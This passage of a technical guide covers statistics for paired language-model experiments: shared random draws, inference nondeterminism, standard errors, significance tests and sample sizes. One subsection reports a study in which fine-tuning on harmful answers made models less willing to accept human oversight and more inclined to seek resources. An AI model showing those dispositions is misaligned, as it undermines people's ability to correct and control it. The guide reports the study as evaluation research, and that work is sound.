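Buffalo and colleagues keep the draws matched by attaching each one to an event. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, does this in a simulated back office where an agent handles customers' orders. The draw for a fault depends on a label containing the tool, the record it acts on, and a count of the times the agent has already made that call. If the first attempt to read order 17 fails in one run, it fails with the same fault in the other, even if one agent checks the stock first. The count gives each retry a new draw, since otherwise a temporary fault would recur on every attempt. Sakib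 leaves free text out of the label so that rewording a request doesn't change the draw.

Agents that share draws can still have different experiences, because the effect of a draw can depend on earlier actions, such as whether the agent has already hit a rate limit. Some events happen in only one condition, so the other condition never uses their draws. Sakib shares the environment's draws to train agents and leaves each agent's token choices independent, but an evaluation can share the draws for both.

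The experimenter has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same, and Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this choice automatically. In their example, a patient has an appointment with one nurse in the first run and with another in the second. Both runs should use the same draw for the patient's infection if the draw belongs to the appointment, but not if it belongs to the pair of people. Someone running an agent experiment likewise has to choose whether to tie a draw to "the third tool call" or to "the first read of order 17".

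They also warn against identifiers that the intervention can change. If a simulator numbers support tickets in order of creation, an extra ticket early in one run renumbers all later ones. Building each ticket's identifier from the customer and the request avoids this.

### A different seed for every prompt

Each prompt should have its own random draws, shared by both conditions. Reusing one seed on every prompt can correlate the errors across prompts, and averaging over more prompts then doesn't remove them.

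Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, make this argument about the other arbitrary choices in a benchmark: the worked examples shown to the model, the task description, the prompt format and the labels on the answer options. Most benchmarks fix these once for all questions. If a choice happens to suit a model, it tends to raise the model's score on many questions at once. Let v be the variance that such choices cause in one question's score, and c the average covariance they cause between two questions. The variance of the average over m questions is

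v/m + (1 − 1/m)c

The first term shrinks as m grows, but the second approaches c. Choosing a new random setting for each question brings c close to zero.

Using one fixed set of worked examples for every prompt can greatly increase the standard error of a paired comparison. Suppose the set shifts the difference between the conditions by the same amount on every prompt, and that this shift has a standard deviation of 0.05 across possible sets. With independent draws, the running example's standard error would rise from 0.029 to 0.058 with 500 prompts, and would still be 0.051 with 5,000. If each prompt had its own random set, used in both conditions, the standard error with 500 prompts would stay at 0.029.

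Li and colleagues demonstrated such shifts by running GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times each on three benchmarks with different worked examples. The best and worst runs differed by up to 12 points. They report that these differences were statistically significant, but picking the best and worst of eight runs makes a significant result likely even by chance. The more important finding for paired experiments is that the models' scores were only weakly correlated across settings. Those of Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B moved in opposite directions, so a fixed setting could favour one model over the other. They report that randomising each question separately gave the same stability as earlier methods with less than half the computation.

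Randomising is sometimes the wrong choice. If a product always uses the same prompt format, the experimenter wants the effect under that format, and averaging over other formats would estimate a different effect.

### Different temperatures and tokenisers

Conditions with different temperatures can still share draws. A sampler applies a temperature τ by dividing the log probabilities by τ, so Gumbel-max sampling picks the token with the largest

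log p(t) + τ g(t)

A lower temperature therefore shrinks the same noise. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities at 0.7 are 0.64 and 0.36, and with shared noise the two conditions pick the same token 96 percent of the time. If one condition has a temperature of zero, its noise vanishes, so C is zero and sharing can't help. Some samplers also remove unlikely tokens before choosing. Each remaining token should keep the noise for its original number in the vocabulary, because renumbering the tokens would mismatch the draws.

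Random draws are harder to match when the models have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Models from different developers usually do. Token 512 may be "the" in one vocabulary and a bracket in another, and the tenth token may fall at a different point in the sentence. Labels based on token numbers and positions then match unrelated events, so C will be close to zero.

An experimenter could instead label each draw with the token's text and the number of characters already written. Both models would then get the same noise for "Paris" after 24 characters, even if they had split the earlier text into different tokens. But if one model writes "Paris" as a single token and the other as "Par" and "is", the draws don't match. The amount of covariance this scheme would recover is unknown, so independent draws with more responses per prompt are the safer choice.

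### Identical requests can give different text

Even with matched draws, two runs of the same model may produce different text. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model's probabilities come from long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes the last digits.

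Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that batching is the main reason the same prompt and random draws can produce different responses. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the processor divides up the sums. A response can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The usual explanation is that a graphics processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

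The laboratory asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so all the responses should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The laboratory then replaced the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The batch-invariant kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26.

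Rounding may matter more when the model samples at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran speculative decoding with the same model as both proposer and checker. With exact arithmetic, the checker would accept every token. It rejected 0.7 percent, because it processes tokens in groups while the proposer processes them one at a time. The average rejection rate equals the average total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, so no sampler could make the proposer and checker agree on more than 99.3 percent of tokens. By the earlier rough estimate for 100-token responses, rounding alone would halve the largest possible C. Ordinary differences in batch size may have a smaller effect.

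Two widely used inference engines (programs that run language models) now offer ways to make results reproducible. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default. A server can get them only by using the batch-invariant mode, while a program that runs the engine directly can instead make its scheduling deterministic. Either way, results are reproducible only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature that needs a fairly recent NVIDIA processor. The developers have verified it on certain models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral families. Each request can have its own seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the SGLang engine, building on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

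Experimenters need to test these modes on their own machines. In *Batch-invariance*, a student report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried several small models with vLLM's first version of the feature and found that none was batch-invariant. They didn't test the model the developers had used, and the code has changed since.

Customers of a commercial interface can't choose the kernels or control the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab notes that such interfaces give different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, and a seed setting can't remove rounding differences. Without a guarantee from the provider, an experimenter should plan the sample size as if C were zero.

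### Three checks before the experiment

The first check is to **compare the baseline with itself using shared seeds**. Every difference should be zero. The second run should go through the intervention's code with its strength set to zero, so that the check also tests, for example, the code that adds a steering vector.

Getting identical responses from two runs of the same model doesn't prove that the draws will stay matched when the conditions differ. If the program sets one seed at the start, the draws stay aligned in this test because both runs produce responses of the same length. They slip only when the intervention changes a response's length. Running the prompts in reverse order the second time exposes this fault, because a correctly labelled draw doesn't depend on what came before it. Reversing the order also changes which requests share a batch, so it tests batch invariance.

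The second check is to **compare the baseline with itself using independent seeds**. Both sets of responses come from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero even if the reward model is badly biased. In the running example, each prompt's difference would have variance 2W_0 = 0.40, so with 500 prompts the average difference should fall within about 0.055 of zero 95 percent of the time. If the average is exactly zero, the seeds probably weren't independent. In vLLM the global seed defaults to 0, so restarting the engine may repeat the earlier draws.

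Kaplan used this check in his study of methods for running models more cheaply. Claude Sonnet 5 rated two sets of responses from an unmodified model on a seven-point scale. The average difference over 220 prompts was −0.05, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.08. He then used the mean of the two ratings as the baseline for every method, which halves the baseline's sampling variance. In the running example with independent draws, this would cut the variance of a difference from 0.42 to 0.32.

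Two baseline runs can't reveal a fault in code that only the intervention uses. Kaplan therefore added a test with speculative decoding, which uses much more complicated code than ordinary generation. Its acceptance rule provably leaves the distribution of responses unchanged, so a nonzero difference would point to a bug. During development, this test revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. In the final study, the difference was 0.05 for a Qwen model and −0.14 for a Llama model. The interval for the Llama model, from −0.27 to −0.01, just excludes zero, which could be due to chance or a remaining fault.

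The third check is to **measure a known effect**, since an experiment that always measured zero difference would pass the first two. The effect should be about as small as the one under study. Suppose a pilot shows that cutting responses in half lowers their scores by 0.50 on average. If a random 10 percent of the responses in one of two baseline runs are cut in half, the average difference between the runs should be −0.05. The two runs need independent seeds, because with shared seeds the other 90 percent of pairs would be identical and the effect would be unrealistically easy to detect.

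Kaplan's known effects were the losses from two methods that skip some of the model's layers, which earlier measurements had put at 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new study found both losses in the same order of size, but about twice as large. He attributes the difference to random sampling and harder prompts, so a known effect is a reliable check on size only under the original measurement conditions.

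Testing the analysis on simulated scores takes less compute than running a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistic before running any model, once with no effect and once with a planted one. This showed whether the test gave too many false alarms and whether it could find the effect.

### Controls in a study of disposition drift

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used similar controls to test whether further training changes a model's tendency to seek resources, accept human oversight or refuse harmful requests. He trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent. The baseline was the model trained only on correct answers, so the comparison separates the effect of the harmful content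 from the effect of further training itself. A separate language model classified each reply as aligned or not.

Every version of the models answered every question twice, with independent draws. On the questions about self-interest, the two samples differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. Of 40 comparisons, 2 had a 95 percent interval that excluded zero, the number expected by chance. The count was 1 for the questions on oversight and 0 for those on harmful requests.

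The known effect came from training on only harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning on, this training lowered Qwen's rate of aligned answers on self-interest from 96.6 to 84.5 percent, a drop the test detected easily. Training sets with smaller shares of harmful answers then gave a measure of the test's sensitivity, which depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before answering.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned rate, reasoning on | Change in aligned rate, reasoning off |
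|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the experiment could reliably detect changes of about 3 points, so a lack of precision alone doesn't explain the near-zero results up to 75 percent. But those results held only in that setting. When reasoning was off, the same trained model was aligned 30 points less often.

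The repeated baseline also showed that readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the smallest change the test could reliably detect. With reasoning on, Kaplan measured most of the harmful shares on different instances from their baseline, and he warns against interpreting differences of that size as drift. Running both conditions on the same server and alternating between them keeps such differences out of the comparison.

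## Uncertainty, assumptions and sample size

A finished experiment produces K score differences on each of N prompts. Their average estimates D, and the standard error measures how far that average is likely to be from D. The calculation is correct only under assumptions about how the experimenter chose the prompts and the random draws.

### The standard error of a paired comparison

The analysis treats each prompt as one observation, however many responses it has:

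1. On each prompt, subtract the baseline score from the intervention score in each of the K pairs, and average the K differences.
2. Average the N prompt averages. The result estimates D.
3. Compute the sample variance S² of the N prompt averages (dividing by N − 1).
4. The standard error is √(S²/N), and a 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The squared standard error estimated in this way is

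[V_d + (W_0 + W_1 − 2C)/K] / N

With shared draws, K = 4 and N = 500, the running example gives 0.07/500, a standard error of 0.012.

A common mistake is to treat all NK differences as independent observations. The K differences on one prompt share the same d(x), so averaging them doesn't reduce V_d. Miller warns against the same mistake with repeated answers to a question. In the running example, the pooled formula makes the standard error 11 percent too small at K = 4 and about half its correct size at K = 32.

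The standard error depends only on S², but planning the next experiment requires estimates of its separate parts. With at least two pairs per prompt, the sample variance of the K differences on each prompt can be averaged over prompts to give s², which estimates W_0 + W_1 − 2C. Then S² − s²/K estimates V_d. This estimate can be slightly negative when V_d is small, in which case the experimenter can plan with V_d = 0.

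With independent draws, any baseline response to a prompt can be paired with any intervention response to it, which gives K² differences. Their average equals the average of the K original differences, so the estimate of D stays the same. The noise estimate improves, though, because C is zero and the analyst can estimate W_0 and W_1 separately and add them, as Wang does. For normal scores with equal sampling variances, this halves the variance of the noise estimate.

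With shared draws, sample j in one condition can be paired only with sample j in the other. Ignoring this in the running example would give a sampling noise of 0.40 instead of 0.20. At K = 4, the estimate of V_d would then be 0.07 − 0.40/4 = −0.03, which is impossible and should prompt a check of the code.

Some teams instead run a whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the overall averages. This leaves out V_d and measures sampling noise imprecisely. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each, with a 50 percent chance of success on every answer. The noise estimate from the five overall averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level scores.

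### One seed for every prompt

The formula also assumes that the random draws on different prompts are independent. Like a fixed set of worked examples, one seed reused on every prompt can add an error that doesn't shrink as N grows. With K = 1, let a(u) be the sampling noise in the score difference, averaged over all prompts, for the shared draws u. Its variance across seeds, A, is also the covariance between the differences on any two prompts, so the variance of the estimate becomes

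A + (V_d + W_0 + W_1 − 2C − A)/N

Gumbel-max sampling shows how A can arise. Reusing a seed gives each token the same noise value at the start of every response. If "Sure" gets a large value, unusually many responses open with it. When an intervention makes "Sure" more likely, this shared noise raises or lowers the intervention's measured effect across all prompts, depending on how the reward model scores such openings.

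Even a small A can make the usual standard error far too low. Suppose A is 0.001 in the running example, less than half a percent of the variance of 0.22. The true standard error with 690 prompts is then 0.036, but the usual formula gives 0.018, because all the scores share one value of u and so contain no information about how much results vary between seeds. If the intervention has no effect, a nominal 5 percent test gives a false alarm about a third of the time. With 6,900 prompts, the rate rises to 73 percent, because the reported standard error shrinks but the error from the seed does not.

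*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) derives the same limit for repeated answers that share a random starting point, such as the first part of their reasoning. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, any number of them gives at most the precision of 1/ρ independent observations. Here ρ is 0.001/0.22, so even a million prompts would give only as much precision as 220 independent ones.

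A separate seed for each prompt removes this dependence, but fine-tuning creates a similar one that sampling seeds can't remove. One training run produces one model, and luck in that run can affect the scores on every prompt. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. More of the differences were statistically significant than chance alone would produce on one benchmark, and fewer on another. A paired experiment with one fine-tuned model can therefore support a claim about that model, but a claim about the training method requires several training runs, each counted as one observation.

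### These prompts or new ones

Including V_d in the standard error means treating the N prompts as a sample from a larger population. If the experimenter cares only about these particular prompts, their effects are fixed, and the only uncertainty comes from the random draws. The squared standard error is then

(W_0 + W_1 − 2C) / (KN)

which the analyst estimates as s²/(KN), so K has to be at least 2. In the running example with K = 1 the choice hardly matters, since 0.20/N replaces 0.22/N. At K = 8, it lowers the variance from 0.045/N to 0.025/N.

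Wang gives two cases where the narrower question is the right one: a driving test with published questions, and a set of important unsolved problems. Most evaluations, however, aim to predict performance on new prompts. Wang's counterexample is two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically and get 50 and 52 right. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the gap is no evidence that it would do better on another 100.

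Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer AIME problems repeatedly. For each problem, they fixed one candidate answer in advance and tested whether the model gave it more than half the time. The test passed on 24 percent of the problems, but the model gave the candidate answer only about 42 percent of the time on average across all the problems. The passes supported claims about individual problems but not about the model's reliability on AIME. Similarly, a steering vector could clearly raise scores on many individual prompts while D is zero or negative.

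An experiment on a random subset of a fixed benchmark falls between the two cases. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for M items out of N_0, in which the between-item part is multiplied by 1 − M/N_0. Scoring half the benchmark thus halves the contribution of V_d to the variance, and scoring all of it removes that contribution. The sampling noise remains in either case.

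Neither formula corrects for a poor choice of prompts. If a team tests only coding prompts but its users mostly ask for help with writing, even a narrow interval applies only to the effect on coding prompts.

### Related prompts

Prompts often come in groups, such as several questions about one document or several messages from one user. If the intervention has similar effects within a group, the prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The clustered standard error accounts for this. To calculate it, we add up the deviations of the prompt averages from the overall average within each group, square each group's sum, add up the squares, divide by N², and take the square root.

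When groups have equal size g, the required number of prompts rises by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (g − 1) r

where r is the correlation between the differences on two prompts in the same group. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of one model's average score by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

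Correlation between prompts in the same group usually affects paired differences less than single scores, because a hard passage lowers both conditions' scores and its effect mostly cancels. In the running example, prompts in a group can share at most the effect d(x), so r can't exceed 0.02/0.22, or 0.09. For groups of three, the design effect is therefore at most 1.18, while for single scores it could reach 2.6. Large groups remain a problem even with pairing, since an r of 0.09 with 100 prompts in each group would raise the required number of prompts tenfold.

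Duplicate prompts are the extreme case of prompts that aren't independent. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, found that 30 task numbers in a simulated household environment covered only 26 distinct tasks, and merged the duplicates into groups before calculating intervals. Prompts taken from user logs also need to be checked for duplicates.

### Small samples and extreme scores

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies it because the average of many independent observations with finite variance is approximately normal, even if the scores are not. The two conditions needn't have equal variances, since the calculation uses only the differences. The intervention may also have different effects on different prompts.

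The number of prompts needed depends on the scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width. The ordinary bootstrap also failed, and the clustered formula was unreliable on small benchmarks. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's accuracy, and Bayesian methods for more complicated designs.

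Differences in reward score rarely cluster at their minimum or maximum, so the normal approximation usually works with fewer prompts. If the differences are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean contains the true effect about 92 percent of the time with 10 prompts and 94.7 percent with 100. Using the t-distribution, which replaces 1.96 with 2.26 for 10 prompts, raises the coverage to 95 percent.

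Right-or-wrong scores can also produce differences that are all zero. In one of Sethi's experiments, two policies had identical outcomes on all 26 distinct tasks. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though identical outcomes on 26 tasks don't prove that the policies are equivalent. If the policies differed on a share p of all tasks, the chance of seeing no difference on n of them would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 10.9 percent for n = 26.

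Rare, extreme scores are harder to deal with. Suppose an intervention raises the average score by 0.05 on most prompts but produces gibberish on one prompt in 1,000, lowering the score there by 10 units. D is then about 0.04, and the variance of a difference is 0.32 instead of 0.22. About half of all experiments with 690 prompts would contain no gibberish. Their estimates would centre on 0.05, with a standard error that is too small, and the experimenter could not detect the problem from the data. If the scores had infinite variance, the standard error would remain unreliable however many prompts the experimenter added.

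If an intervention turns some responses into gibberish, the extreme reward differences that result are real effects of the intervention. Deleting them makes the interval narrower but changes the quantity being estimated. It is better to read the responses behind the largest differences and report the average with and without those differences. If only one or two prompts account for the result, the experiment needs more prompts.

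### What each test assumes

Checking whether the confidence interval for D excludes zero is a test of D = 0. Software packages offer several other tests for paired data, and their null hypotheses differ.

| Test | Method | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Divide the average difference by its standard error | D = 0 |
| Paired bootstrap | Resample prompts with replacement and recompute the average each time | D = 0 |
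| Sign-flip test | Flip the signs of randomly chosen prompt differences and recompute the average | The two conditions are interchangeable on every prompt |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Rank the differences by absolute size and compare the ranks of gains and losses | The differences are symmetric around zero |

The t-test works in large samples because the average of the differences becomes approximately normal, even if the individual differences do not. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), an evaluation framework, justifies the test by incorrectly saying that the differences themselves become approximately normal.

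In the paired bootstrap, each resample must keep all K pairs of a chosen prompt together and, if the prompts are grouped, all the prompts of a chosen group. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests language models on altered French text, draws 10,000 resamples of whole groups, such as all questions about one passage. It adds one to both the count of extreme resamples and the total so that the p-value is never zero. For a simple average, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, and Wang shows that it gives the same answer as the variance formula. Kotawala recommends the bootstrap for graded scores. In simulations with 500 right-or-wrong questions, Kotawala found that its false-alarm rate stayed within 0.9 percentage points of the nominal 5 percent.

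The sign-flip test has a stricter null hypothesis, that the two conditions are interchangeable on every prompt. If an intervention raises scores by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers them by 0.2 on the other half, D is zero but the conditions aren't interchangeable on any prompt. With hundreds of prompts this rarely matters, because the test then behaves much like a t-test.

With very few prompts, the sign-flip test shows how little evidence there is. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, checks every possible pattern of signs when there are 12 or fewer items. Five prompts have 32 patterns, so even if all five differences are positive, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The earlier five-prompt example, where the average was 4.8 standard errors above zero, would therefore not be significant at the 5 percent level. A t-test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.009, but it assumes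 that the differences are normally distributed, which five values can't confirm.

The Wilcoxon test can even indicate an effect in the opposite direction from the average. Suppose that 90 of 100 prompts gain about 0.1 and the other 10 lose about 1.5. The average change is −0.06. The losses have the ten highest ranks, but the 90 gains have a much larger total rank, so the test indicates a strong improvement, at 5.4 standard errors. Using ranks also makes the test less sensitive to extreme scores. The test is useful for checking whether gains are typical, but not for estimating D.

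A p-value also depends on the scorer. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading responses against written criteria, compared research assistants from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions. Google's system led by 0.073 (p = 0.003) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 0.039 (p = 0.219) with Gemini 3 Flash. The second estimate lies inside the first one's 95 percent interval, 0.027 to 0.117, so the results don't show that the judges disagree, although *Autorubric* concludes that the ranking depends on the judge. Testing for disagreement would require comparing, question by question, the score difference between the two systems under each judge.

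### Several comparisons and early stopping

A team that tests 20 interventions that have no effect at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this nearly doubles the required sample in the running example, from 690 prompts to about 1,310.

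Holm's method gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* applies it to 48 comparisons at once, covering six models, two strengths of alteration and four measures. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a team screening many ideas before a confirmatory experiment.

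Bonferroni and Holm also work when all 20 interventions share the same baseline responses. If those responses score low by chance, every intervention looks better than it is, so several small improvements that appear together aren't independent evidence.

Checking the results repeatedly while the experiment runs causes the same kind of error. If the team checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 19 percent. Anytime-valid tests allow any number of checks by setting a stricter threshold. In Kotawala's analysis of a benchmark with 12,032 questions, the stricter threshold multiplied the required sample size by 2.15. An experimenter who can fix N in advance doesn't need the larger sample.

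### How many prompts an experiment needs

Let σ² be the variance of one prompt's average difference. The standard error is then σ/√N. A two-sided 5 percent test finds a positive effect when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80 percent of the time. So D has to equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for N gives

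N = 7.85 σ² / D²

The table applies this to the running example, with D = 0.05 and K = 1. The last column instead gives the smallest effect that 500 responses per condition can detect 80 percent of the time.

| Design | σ² | Prompts per condition | Total responses | Detectable effect with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 2.02 | 6,340 | 12,680 | 0.178 |
| Same prompts | 0.42 | 1,320 | 2,640 | 0.081 |
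| Same prompts and draws | 0.22 | 690 | 1,380 | 0.059 |

Halving the effect quadruples every required sample size. The D in the formula should be the smallest effect that would change the team's decision. A pilot's estimate of the effect is a poor substitute because, with 100 prompts and four pairs each, its standard error is 0.026, half the size of the effect.

The pilot's variance estimate is more reliable. If scores are roughly normal, the pilot data imply a σ² of about 0.19 to 0.25 for a single pair, which would require 590 to 790 prompts. The 800 prompts in the earlier protocol are enough for that whole range.

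An experimenter can take a sample size from a calculator for unpaired data and multiply it by 1 − ρ to account for pairing, where ρ is the correlation between the two conditions' scores. Kotawala warns that this works only if the calculator's figure includes the variance of both conditions. If it includes only one, the result is about half the required sample size.

In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65 and 60 percent and the correlation is 0.30. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028, but the one-condition formula gives 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. Kotawala reports that G*Power and R's pwr package both return 736. That looks wrong for pwr, whose function for two proportions uses the two-condition formula and should return about 1,471. Calculating σ² directly from the paired differences removes the need to know which formula a calculator uses.

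In the running example with independent draws, the shortcut gives about 650 prompts instead of 1,320. An experiment with about 650 prompts would detect the effect only about half the time.

### How many samples per prompt

An experimenter can also increase precision by generating more responses to each prompt. The best number depends on what prompts and responses cost. Let c_p be the cost of obtaining one prompt and c_s the cost of generating and scoring one pair of responses. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_p + K c_s) prompts. Substituting this into the variance of the estimate gives

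(c_p + K c_s) [V_d + (W_0 + W_1 − 2C)/K] / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is K c_s V_d, which grows with K, and the other is c_p (W_0 + W_1 − 2C)/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best K is

K = √[ (c_p/c_s) × (W_0 + W_1 − 2C)/V_d ]

In the running example with shared draws, the variance ratio is 0.20/0.02 = 10. If a prompt uses as much of the budget as a pair of responses, the best K is √10, or about 3. The next table gives the budget needed to detect D = 0.05 with 80 percent power when each prompt and each pair uses one unit.

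| Pairs per prompt, K | Prompts | Pairs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 690 | 1,380 |
| 2 | 380 | 750 | 1,130 |
| 3 | 270 | 820 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 220 | 880 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 140 | 1,130 | 1,270 |

Using three pairs per prompt instead of one cuts the total cost by about a fifth. The total cost barely changes between two and four pairs, so a rough estimate of V_d is enough to choose K, the number of pairs per prompt. If experts have to write the prompts and each prompt costs ten times as much as a pair, the best K rises to 10.

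When prompts are free, as they nearly are for a company with millions of them logged, the formula gives a K of zero, which in practice means one pair per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic with a fixed number of responses, as do Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe for their test of reliability.

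A fixed benchmark can run out of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Adding questions, the usual strategy, stopped reducing the error once every question was in use. After that, extra calls have to go to repeated responses or, if the experimenter wants to average over them, different prompt wordings. In Miller's example with 198 questions, his formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Correcting the variance error described earlier changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

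K can vary by prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on building evaluations around a theory of capability, proposes Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of samples proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, estimated from a first round of samples. Paired comparisons should use the standard deviation of the differences instead. If half the prompts have a noise variance of 0.04 and the other half 0.36, this allocation reduces the sampling variance of the average by 20 percent compared with an equal split. The gain will be smaller in practice, because a first round of two or three pairs measures each prompt's noise poorly. Whatever the allocation, every prompt should count equally in the final average, or the noisy prompts will have too much influence on D.

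### The resolution of published comparisons

Kotawala uses the sample-size formula to check whether existing benchmarks are large enough for the rankings based on them. The resolution ratio is

q = N/N*

where N is the number of questions in the benchmark and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1.

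For a single pair of models, q is the squared test statistic divided by 7.85, so it contains the same information as the p-value. Requiring a q of at least 1 is stricter than requiring significance, since a result that just reaches significance, at 1.96 standard errors, has a q of 0.49. A gap with q below 1 may still be real, but an experiment of the same size would often miss a true gap that small. The steering result in the earlier protocol, 0.055 with a standard error of 0.017, has a q of 1.4.

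On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairwise gaps were unresolved: all 7 gaps of 2 percentage points or less, and 4 of the 10 between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. One of the small gaps was between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The p-value was 0.049 by one standard test and 0.054 by another. Resolving a gap of that size would take about 20,000 questions.

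Kotawala also checked the formula on real scores by drawing 1,000 random samples of the recommended size for each of three pairs of models. The tests detected the gap in 80 to 83 percent of the samples.

Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved when Kotawala treated the 12,032 questions as independent. Clustering the questions by their 14 subjects raised the count to 6. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001 across pairs of models, but with about 859 questions per subject, even small correlations matter. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and clustering raised the number of questions needed to resolve that gap from about 430 to 13,621 because the size of the gap varied between subjects.

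The count also depends on the choice of groups. Splitting each subject in two left 5 gaps unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all 9 unresolved. Whether any correction is right depends on the claim. Treating subjects as clusters suits a claim about new subjects, because the 14 tested are then a sample. If the claim concerns only these 14 subjects, in these proportions, differences between them don't add sampling error, and the correction overstates the uncertainty.

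Sethi applied the ratio to an experiment on methods that replace a model's answer when confidence in it is low. The experiment had 60 mathematics problems, but detecting a 5-point improvement would have taken 157, so q was 0.38. Only four of the 60 first answers were wrong, and even a perfect method could have corrected only those. Four improvements and no losses give a two-sided p-value of 0.125, and significance requires at least six improvements. Counting the baseline errors before the comparison would have shown that no method could produce a significant improvement.

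## Where paired comparisons fail or answer a different question

Even when a paired comparison has plenty of prompts and a correct standard error, sharing the random draws may add noise instead of removing it, or the average difference in scores may not measure what the experimenter needs to know.

### When shared draws add noise

Shared draws nearly halve the sample size needed in the running example because the within-prompt covariance C is 0.10. C can also be negative for full-length responses, as it was in the earlier example with three one-token answers.

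Suppose an early random draw decides whether a response includes a worked example, which happens half the time. Baseline responses are short, so a worked example raises their scores by 0.40. The intervention asks for thorough answers, which are already long, so a worked example makes them too long and lowers their scores by 0.40. With shared draws, the worked example appears in both responses or in neither, which moves one score 0.20 above its average for the prompt and the other 0.20 below. If the rest of the sampling noise is unrelated between the conditions, C is −0.20 × 0.20 = −0.04.

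| Draws | C | Variance of one difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, running example | 0.10 | 0.22 | 690 |
| Independent | – | 0.42 | 1,320 |
| Shared, worked-example case | −0.04 | 0.50 | 1,570 |

The estimate and its standard error remain valid, so the only harm is that the experiment needs 19 percent more prompts than it would with independent draws.

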